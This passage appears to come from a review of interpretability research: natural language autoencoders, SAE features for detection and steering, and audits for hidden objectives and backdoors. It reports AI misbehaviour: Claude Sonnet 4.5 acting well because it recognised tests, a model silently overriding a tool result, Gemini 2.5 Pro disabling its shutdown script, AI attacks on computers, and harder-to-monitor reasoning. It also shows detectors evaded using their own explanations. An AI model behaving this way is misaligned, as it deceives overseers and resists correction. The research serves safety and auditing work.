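The warm start and the penalty therefore keep the text readable. In early runs without a warm start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sometimes got garbled text even as the variance explained rose. The warm start also affects what the texts say. Denamganaï cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner, who warm-started one autoencoder on deliberately implausible claims. After training, it explained 0.68 of the variance, compared with 0.70 for a normal autoencoder, but a judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% of the normal one's.

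This also makes it harder to interpret texts that read like a model's private thoughts. The warm-start prompt asked Claude to write about what a language model must be "thinking about", so the verbaliser learned this style from Claude's guesses. Reconstruction training then rewarded such statements only if they helped rebuild the activation.

### Tests for hidden codes and false claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by changing the wording of the texts before the reconstructor read them. Paraphrasing, translating into French and shuffling the bullet points barely reduced the variance explained, and this reduction did not grow during training. Short summaries reduced it much more, but they also removed information. The two models therefore seem to communicate mostly through the ordinary meaning of the text.

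Denamganaï tested for private conventions by giving the texts to a reconstructor from a different model family. For Qwen2.5-7B, this outside reconstructor was at least as good as the original at using the texts to tell true accounts of a conversation from false ones. For Gemma 3 12B, the original reconstructor did better when the true account kept its original wording, so some pairs may share conventions that an outside reconstructor misses.

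False claims are a bigger problem. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a text that quotes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which did not appear in the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims from texts about ordinary passages and compare them with the originals. A substantial share were false, and this share stayed roughly flat during training. Three patterns help a reader decide which claims to trust:

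- **Themes are more reliable than details.** For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser was right about the subject but named a specific source that the passage did not mention.
- **Repeated claims are more often true.** The researchers ran the verbaliser on the last 10 tokens of each passage. Claims that also appeared at earlier tokens were more likely to be true than those that appeared only at the last.
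- **Removing a true claim usually hurts reconstruction more.** This pattern holds on average but is too noisy to settle whether a particular claim is true.

The last test also suggests why training doesn't remove false claims. Deleting a false claim related to the passage hurt reconstruction more than deleting an unrelated one. The reconstructor can still infer from the name of the wrong Korean king that the passage is about Korean history, so training can reward the verbaliser for including that name.

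Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that the problem grows with training. They repeated the method on three open models, and their measures of unsupported content rose by up to 11 percentage points as reconstruction improved. In the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models, 76–93% of claims were either unsupported or contradicted by the input. This range includes claims that the input neither supports nor rules out, so it is not a rate of proven falsehoods. It also comes from different models and a different judge, so it doesn't directly contradict the flat rate for Claude.

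Given only one of these texts, from any of the four autoencoders, a judge still picked the true continuation of the input from 10 options 97–99% of the time. A text can contain enough correct information for this task even if it also contains many false details.

All these checks concern claims about the input, which anyone can compare with the text. Claims about what the model believes or intends are more interesting, but there is no comparable reference to check them against.

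### Changing the rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse"

Researchers can test some claims about internal plans by intervening. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", this time with Claude Opus 4.6. At the line break, before the model had started the second line, the verbaliser's text mentioned rabbits several times.

The researchers edited this text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the difference between them gave a steering direction:

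Δ = AR(edited text) − AR(original text)

h_new = h + α‖h‖ × Δ ÷ ‖Δ‖

Here α sets the strength of the steering, so an α of 0.5 adds a vector half as long as the original activation. The researchers added this vector only at the line break and at the layer on which they had trained the autoencoder. At strengths of 0.5 and above, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

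The experiment shows that the text had some connection to what the model wrote next. It is weaker evidence of a plan, because the edited text contained the word "mouse" and the vector might just have made that word more likely. Replacing the entire activation with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6. On Claude Haiku 3.5, the same kind of replacement consistently produced "mouse" when the researchers used the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

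A second experiment avoids the problem of naming the new answer. A system prompt contained a function that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers edited the verbaliser's text to say that even numbers were penalised, and steered the model with the difference at one token of the system prompt. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when it was steered with a random vector. But its original tendency to give even numbers depended on small details of the set-up, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

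They take this as evidence that the text captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld argue that the same result would follow if the activation represented the task instructions or a tendency towards a particular output. The intervention shows that the activation affected the choice, but not that the activation represented a belief.

### What a reader can learn from the text

A reader can know that a text contains some true information without knowing which of its claims to accept. To test this, Denamganaï wrote a short true account of each of about 95 conversations, along with rival accounts that changed one or two facts. A judge read the autoencoder's text and ranked the accounts. The score is scaled so that 0 is the judge's result when reading text from the wrong conversation and 1 is a perfect ranking.

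The judge closed only 12% of this distance with texts from Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% with texts from Gemma 3 12B. A judge that read the conversation itself closed 92–100%. The texts were much better for the easier task of identifying which conversation an account described. This fits the training reward, which does not require the verbaliser to rule out a similar but false account.

Reading the conversation is enough to answer those questions, so Denamganaï also tested one that it leaves open: whether a hint caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. The correct labels came from running the model again without the hint. Linear probes found this information in the activations, with an AUROC of 0.72–0.73 for Qwen and 0.76–0.87 for Gemma. But none of the autoencoders' 1,095 texts mentioned a hint, and judges who read them did little better than the baseline. The test covered one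 token position in two fairly small models, so a hint might appear in texts from other positions.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a case where the texts did add something. They had Qwen3-8B predict a blogger's age group, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate with the autoencoder texts than with the original text. This suggests that Qwen's activations contained inferences that its direct answers did not reflect. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the original text alone, so a stronger model would be the better tool for these questions.

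### Attempts to improve the method

Bazzani and Mossing also found that more training can make the texts less useful. Across 12 training runs, every test score improved in the first 100 steps. After that, the texts revealed less about how the model had solved a mathematics problem and when a book was written, even though reconstruction kept improving. A text has limited room, so training may replace useful information with details that help more with reconstruction. Variance explained is therefore a poor guide to when to stop training.

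Penalising false claims throughout training made the texts vague. For a passage about a Korean language event with gift cards from Cornell, the normal verbaliser wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and Loyola, while the penalised one wrote only of a likely university setting. Bazzani and Mossing instead rewarded accuracy only in a final 50 steps, which made the checkable claims more accurate with little increase in vagueness.

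Their other changes gave the verbaliser activations from 28 layers instead of one, along with a weighted average of activations from earlier tokens. The combined method beat the original on most of their tests, but not at detecting whether a hint had influenced an answer.

Lek and colleagues changed the reward instead. The original reconstructor makes a single best guess, so useful information can go unrewarded. Suppose an activation points up, down, left or right with equal probability. The text "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, but the average of left and right is still zero, so the best single guess does not improve. Their method, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards texts that help it remove the noise. If the noisy copy points partly up and partly right, the reconstructor can use "horizontal" to infer that the activation probably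 points right.

On three open models, Flow-NLA's texts were about as useful as those from the original method and contained fewer unsupported claims. For Gemma 3 12B, the share of unsupported or contradicted claims fell from 78% to 61%.

### Comparison with the staged route

| | Described features | Natural language autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Output at one token | A list of active features, each with a short description | Several short paragraphs |
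| Reuse | One description serves every text on which the feature is active | Each activation needs a new text |
| Mechanism | Researchers can calculate how features affect one another | The text may suggest a mechanism but does not trace it |
| What it can miss | Concepts that the dictionary lacks | Information that does not help reconstruction or is hard to put into words |
| Typical error | A description that is too broad or too narrow | Invented details |

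The main advantage of going straight to text is that the text can combine ideas. A dictionary might have features for "Russian" and "user", but a verbaliser can write that the user's first language is probably Russian. The text can also include a possibility that nobody thought to ask about, and researchers don't have to work out what a feature means from dozens of examples.

The main drawback is that nobody can see how the verbaliser reached its text. A researcher can check exactly why an SAE feature was active, because the encoder is a simple calculation. The verbaliser is a whole language model, and it may add its own inferences to what the activation encodes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which part of an activation led to a given claim.

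The method also takes more compute. Training an autoencoder for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, not counting the warm start. The verbaliser then writes about 500 tokens per activation, so covering a transcript of 10,000 tokens means generating 5 million. Bazzani and Mossing generated less text by averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens, which works when the relevant information is spread over a passage but can hide a signal at a single token. However, *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an autoencoder can be reused on lightly fine-tuned copies of a model with little loss in variance explained.

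The two approaches can also work together. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' cases, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. The verbaliser's texts suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and used that answer instead of the tool's.

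The researchers checked this explanation with an attribution graph, which supported it. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, before it called the tool. The model then drew on both its own result and the tool's for its final answer, but more strongly on its own. The texts also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave the answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the conflict, not that it had planned to deceive. The graph does not test that interpretation, because it shows which number influenced the answer more, not how the model regarded the choice.

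## How well the whole pipeline serves practical tasks

People hope to use interpretability to detect harmful requests, change how a model behaves and find faults that its developers missed. Researchers can also attempt each of these tasks with simpler methods that don't use features or descriptions, so they can test the whole pipeline by comparing the results.

### Why good scores at each stage are not enough

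Suppose that an explanation is a chain of five features, and that each description is right 80% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33

About two in three such explanations would therefore contain at least one wrong description.

The errors are probably not independent, because the same explainer usually writes all the descriptions, using the same collection of texts. With an average description score of 80%, the share of explanations that are entirely right could be anywhere from 80%, if all the errors fall in the same explanations, to none, if every explanation has exactly one wrong description.

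Errors may also depend on the prompt. Suppose that descriptions are right 95% of the time on ordinary prompts and 20% of the time on unusual ones, and that four in five test prompts are ordinary. The average is still 80%. About 62% of explanations are free of errors, which is more than if errors were independent. But almost every explanation for an unusual prompt contains an error, and auditors often care most about unusual prompts, such as attempts to get round a model's safety training.

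A stage score can also improve without making the features more useful, as the SAEBench results showed for reconstruction. Researchers who tested SAE features as classifiers give the same warning in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*. Description scores may be a somewhat better guide to steering. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) cites earlier work that found some correlation between a feature's interpretability and how well it steers. That correlation was clearest in JumpReLU SAEs with a low L0, although the paper's own results suggest that a low L0 may not be crucial.

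### Detecting harmful requests and known concepts

In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAE features help to detect prompts with harmful intent, using layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Their 4,046 training prompts were harmful requests from one public dataset and harmless ones from another.

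To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks (text meant to get round a model's safety training) to some harmful prompts. They also made some harmful-looking prompts innocuous, for example by asking only how many words the request contained. A second test set had 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and edits that were not in the training data.

The researchers expected a classifier with only a few SAE features to do well on this second set. Such a classifier has less room to learn accidental patterns than an ordinary linear probe, which uses every number in the activation vector. The results went the other way:

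- The linear probe had a perfect AUROC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and about 0.999 on the second set.
- The best single SAE feature was much worse and could not even fit the training data.
- A classifier with about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on the second set.
- Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The SAE loses some of the relevant information. A linear probe trained on the reconstructed activations instead of the real ones scored about 0.002 lower on familiar prompts and 0.048 lower on the second set, so a test on familiar prompts alone would have missed most of the loss. Smith and colleagues suggest other possible causes: harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts that the model uses, or the dictionary may lack some of the directions it needs.

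Samuel Marks, the lead author of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, objected that even a perfect dictionary might fail this test. In Marks's view, the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which is not really a claim about SAEs. Software also chose the classifiers' features from the training labels, without using descriptions of the features. Marks thinks a fairer test would have people read about the features and decide which ones the classifier may use, as in the earlier experiment with professors and nurses. The result still counts against the hope of finding a clean "harmful intent" feature in the dictionary.

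Other work on detection has had similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE classifiers with ordinary ones on a wide range of datasets. According to Smith and colleagues' summary, the SAE classifiers did better only rarely, when the labels were badly corrupted or possibly when there was little data. Kantamneni and colleagues saw promising results for SAEs several times, but the results disappeared whenever the team worked hard to find a strong baseline.

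*AxBench* (2025) is a benchmark for detecting concepts and steering towards them. In the detection test, a language model writes some responses that contain a given concept and others that do not. The benchmark then measures how well an SAE feature, chosen because its description matches the concept, distinguishes the two sets. SAE features had an average AUROC of 0.695. Difference in means, a much simpler method, scored 0.942. Its direction is the average activation with the concept minus the average activation without it.

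This comparison favours difference in means, which learns from examples of the concept, while the SAE feature depends on an accurate description. A feature with a wrong label will fail even if it detects something else perfectly. But anyone searching a dictionary for a concept must rely on its labels, so the low score reflects a real problem for them.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used neurons in open models to detect harmful text. A Claude agent or a similarity search chose the neurons without labelled examples, using the passages that activated them, their automatic descriptions and the tokens they promoted. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They are therefore most useful when no labelled examples are available yet.

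### Steering a model

To test steering, *AxBench* gives the model an instruction and tries to make it bring a particular concept into its answer. A judge model rates the answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three points: whether it includes the concept, whether it follows the instruction and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

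An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 on the three points scores 1.5, and an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0. This penalises steering so strong that the model only repeats the concept. Steering with SAE features averaged 0.165, while asking for the concept in the prompt averaged 0.894.

Jørgensen and Hansen point out that prompting has an advantage, because developers train these models to follow instructions. They also suspected that AxBench had used poorly labelled features, so they replaced the automatic descriptions with labels from human-tagged data:

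1. They ran Gemma 2 on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball".
2. For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, and checked how well a cutoff on that share predicted each tag.
3. They dropped features that seemed to have little effect on the output.
4. They kept the 50 best pairs of feature and tag, and chose a steering strength for each pair separately.

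The resulting features steered nearly as well as LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small number of extra weights, but still worse than prompting. The SAE had therefore learned some features that steer well, but people had not found them through the automatic descriptions.

This only partly defends the pipeline, because the method needs labelled data, which someone could also use to train a steering vector directly. It also keeps only the concepts for which the dictionary has a good feature, whereas a user usually has a particular concept in mind. The LoRA score came from AxBench, so it covers different concepts.

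Shone and Dunlap got a similar result with less preparation. Using a neuron's output vector as a steering direction changed the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. The same neurons did less well in detection. This may be because a neuron's output is more consistent than the inputs that activate it, as with the "John" neuron.

Steering has already helped with testing a model before release. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that its rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAE features did no better despite years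 of work on them.

A direction that works in one test may behave differently in another. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each worked for their own task but steered towards an unrelated task when added together. Hewitt created these vectors deliberately, so the results do not show how often ordinary features behave this way. They do show that a description tested at one strength may be wrong at another, and that features intended for use together also need to be tested together.

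### A text detector that depends on its descriptions

In most of these tests, a description only helps someone to choose a feature. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, made descriptions part of the product. Schools, journals and employers use detectors of AI-written text to make decisions about people, who usually cannot find out why a detector flagged their work. Dugan and colleagues built a detector that gives its reasons:

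1. They ran Gemma 2 2B on a text, and SAEs at four layers extracted features. For each feature, they kept its highest activation anywhere in the text.
2. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite described each feature using 10 documents. It then read the description and guessed how strongly each of 50 other documents would activate the feature.
3. They calculated the correlation between the guesses and the true levels, and dropped features that scored below a threshold, usually 0.7.
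4. They trained a simple linear classifier on the remaining features, with a penalty that favoured using few of them.

For any text, the detector can then list the features that contributed most to its verdict, along with their descriptions.

They built three versions. The first used the public Gemma Scope SAEs unchanged. For the second, they trained those SAEs further on texts from the detection task. For the third, they fine-tuned Gemma itself as a detector and then adapted the SAEs to it. The table compares these with the fine-tuned detector on its own and with a classifier that uses hand-designed features of style, such as punctuation and parts of speech. F1 combines precision and recall. The last column gives the share of AI-written texts that each detector caught when it wrongly flagged 5% of human-written ones.

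| Detector | F1, familiar data | F1, new data | AI texts caught, new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Gemma | 98.0 | 75.2 | 53.2% |
| Hand-designed style features | 77.9 | 72.0 | 33.6% |
| Public SAEs, all features | 91.4 | 88.9 | 81.8% |
| Public SAEs, well-described features | 89.4 | 80.9 | 61.3% |
| Adapted SAEs, all features | 92.6 | 92.2 | 89.1% |
| Adapted SAEs, well-described features | 91.0 | 92.2 | 89.2% |
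| SAEs on fine-tuned Gemma, well-described features | 96.8 | 75.4 | 49.1% |

With the adapted SAEs, removing poorly described features barely reduced performance on new data, but with the public SAEs it reduced performance a lot. The pipeline can therefore give readable reasons with little loss of performance, but only if the dictionary has enough well-described features for the task.

The SAE classifiers in Dugan and colleagues' study did well on new data, although Smith and colleagues had found the opposite. The baselines may explain the difference. Smith and colleagues compared SAE features with a linear probe on the same activations, but Dugan and colleagues' main results include no such probe. Their classifiers' advantage may therefore come from the original Gemma model's activations and not from splitting them into features. Dugan and colleagues suggest that Gemma had already learned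 to separate AI text from human text during its original training.

They also tested whether the listed reasons were the real reasons for the verdict. For each active feature, they had Gemini rewrite the text to remove only what the description mentioned. If the description and the feature's stated importance were accurate, the verdict should have shifted by the expected amount. The rank correlation between expected and actual shifts was 0.69–0.81 on academic peer reviews but only 0.36–0.62 on more varied text. Keeping only well-described features raised the correlation, which suggests this filter makes the stated reasons more accurate.

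In another test, Gemini rewrote AI-written texts to pass as human. When it was asked only to make the text sound human, it changed the detector's verdict in at most 8.7% of cases. When it had the list of features and could revise three times, it succeeded in 60–100% of cases. This suggests that the lists leave out little that matters. It also means that people can use a detector's detailed explanations to evade it.

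The descriptions showed what the detector had learned. In peer reviews, one feature was active on a double colon after a bold heading, a pattern found in 11 human documents and more than 54,000 written by GPT-4o. Another was active on the word "thorough". A feature for "I" at the start of a sentence counted as evidence of a human author. The version built on the public SAEs relied more on the type of document, such as web code or software licences. A person can decide whether these clues are a fair basis for a verdict and remove those that are not, which is impossible with the fine-tuned detector alone.

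With 50 documents per feature, a correlation of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.07, so features near the filter's threshold may pass or fail by chance. An overly broad description can also score highly, as with the "stop" feature earlier. Dugan and colleagues had language models turn some descriptions into exact search patterns, and about half matched their features almost perfectly. The rest were too broad to varying degrees.

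### Auditing a model for hidden behaviour

In detection and steering, the researcher knows the concept in advance, but an auditor may not. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three discovered it using SAE features, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts, failed.

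This result was promising for SAEs because nobody had told the teams which concept to look for. But the successful teams had several tools, so their success does not show how much the features contributed. Marks later wrote that semantic search, which finds training documents by meaning, was also a good baseline for the task. SAEs may therefore be more useful to an auditor who cannot see the training data.

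Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later based a task on this experiment, with AI agents as the auditors. Agents that had natural language autoencoders, which turn activations directly into text, beat the baselines. The autoencoders' false claims may do less harm here than in other settings, because an agent can treat each claim as a lead and check it against the model's behaviour. An agent that skipped this check would pass on the errors.

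Shone and Dunlap used neurons to audit fine-tuned models. They compared each neuron in the fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, which avoids describing everything the model can do. The test models had several kinds of planted fault. Some had backdoors, which change a model's behaviour when a trigger appears. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly more widely. The neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. Shone and Dunlap also studied models that had supposedly unlearned dangerous facts about cybersecurity, and concluded that most of the methods they tested hid the knowledge instead of removing it.

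Researchers planted nearly all the faults in these tests, and a fault that develops by accident may leave fainter or more scattered traces. But planting a fault is the only easy way to know whether an auditor has found the right answer.

Researchers can sometimes find and test the cause of a model's behaviour without using an SAE or otherwise examining its internals. Google DeepMind researchers studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. They read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown mattered more. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

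### Where descriptions may help most

These results suggest that descriptions help most in finding something nobody thought to look for, because a researcher can read through them for ideas about what to investigate. They help least when labelled examples of a concept already exist, because a researcher can then train a probe for exactly that concept.

While preparing their data, Smith and colleagues found that one of the SAE features that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a classifier could have succeeded without detecting harm. The researchers corrected this and similar faults before training the linear probe, so the probe benefited from the SAE, although it then outperformed the SAE.

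However, simpler tools can also lead to such discoveries. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs to find accidental patterns in datasets, then got similar results with simpler methods, such as looking at the texts that an ordinary linear probe scored highest. It is therefore a hypothesis that descriptions are most likely to help with this kind of discovery, and each case still needs a comparison with other ways of searching.

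Marks disagrees that discovery is the main benefit, and attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to it. Marks sees more value in cases where people know what they want to control but cannot collect data that isolates it. For example, a model trained on human ratings may learn to give the answer the rater believes instead of the one supported by the model's information. If the two answers agree throughout the available data, labels cannot distinguish the two behaviours, but a person might still recognise the features for each.

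Classifying biographies as those of professors or nurses was a small example of this, because the training data did not separate gender from profession. But Marks acknowledges that deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well, so the task was easier than it looked. Another researcher asked whether the problem would arise in practice if people put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability.

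A direct test of the hypothesis would give all auditors the same models and the same time, but give feature descriptions to only some of them. Only some of the hidden behaviours would come with labelled examples. The auditors without descriptions would still need good tools, including semantic search and the model's written reasoning. If the hypothesis is right, descriptions should make a clear difference only for the behaviours without examples.

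### The dispute over research priorities

Researchers disagree about how the field should respond to these results. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Instead, it would choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on "proxy tasks", tests on current models that stand in for the eventual goal. It would start with the simplest methods, such as prompting and probes, and develop new ones only when those failed.

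The team gave its own work on SAEs as a reason. It had spent much of 2024 improving the balance between reconstruction and sparsity without learning much about what SAEs were good for. It learned more from practical tests, including the one on harmful prompts. The team also argued that a complete account of a model still seemed far off, because dictionaries still left large errors, models often compensated when researchers removed a part, and important behaviour now involved long reasoning and tool use. It described ambitious work as one bet among several and wanted to judge it by the same practical results, but did not call for it to stop.

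Supporters of the ambitious approach make two main arguments for understanding mechanisms in full. First, partial methods give only a little information at a time. Supporters compare using them to debugging a program by printing a few values, when a proper debugger would show at once which assumptions were wrong. Second, future systems may differ greatly from current ones, and people who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working.

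They also argue that the field can measure progress without practical tasks, using tests of simulated activations and of circuits like those described earlier. Existing methods score zero on the strictest versions of these tests, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. Circuits have also become much smaller in recent years, notably in models trained with sparse weights.

Critics reply that no one could hold all the details of a large model in mind, and that a partial explanation might be wrong because it misses some hidden structure. They see little difference between the ambitious approach and the pragmatic one if the goal is only an explanation good enough to rely on.

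The two sides disagree most about when understanding becomes useful. Marks argues that if interpretability will ever be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already. On that view, failures on present tasks are strong evidence against a method. People who expect the main benefits only from much more complete explanations will give those failures less weight. The timing of advanced AI matters too. The DeepMind team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and particularly values results that could arrive in the next two to five.

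On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team, which developed much of the three-stage approach, was also now concentrating on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team had found it difficult to achieve a complete account of a model's mechanisms.

Lindsey's main reason is that the models have changed. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Reading a model's reasoning, which was enough to explain Gemini's resistance to shutdown, may therefore work less often in future. Lindsey also points to real incidents, including attacks by AI systems on other people's computers, in which investigators needed to know why the model made its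 decisions.

The new priorities include monitoring for misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words, and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary defence.
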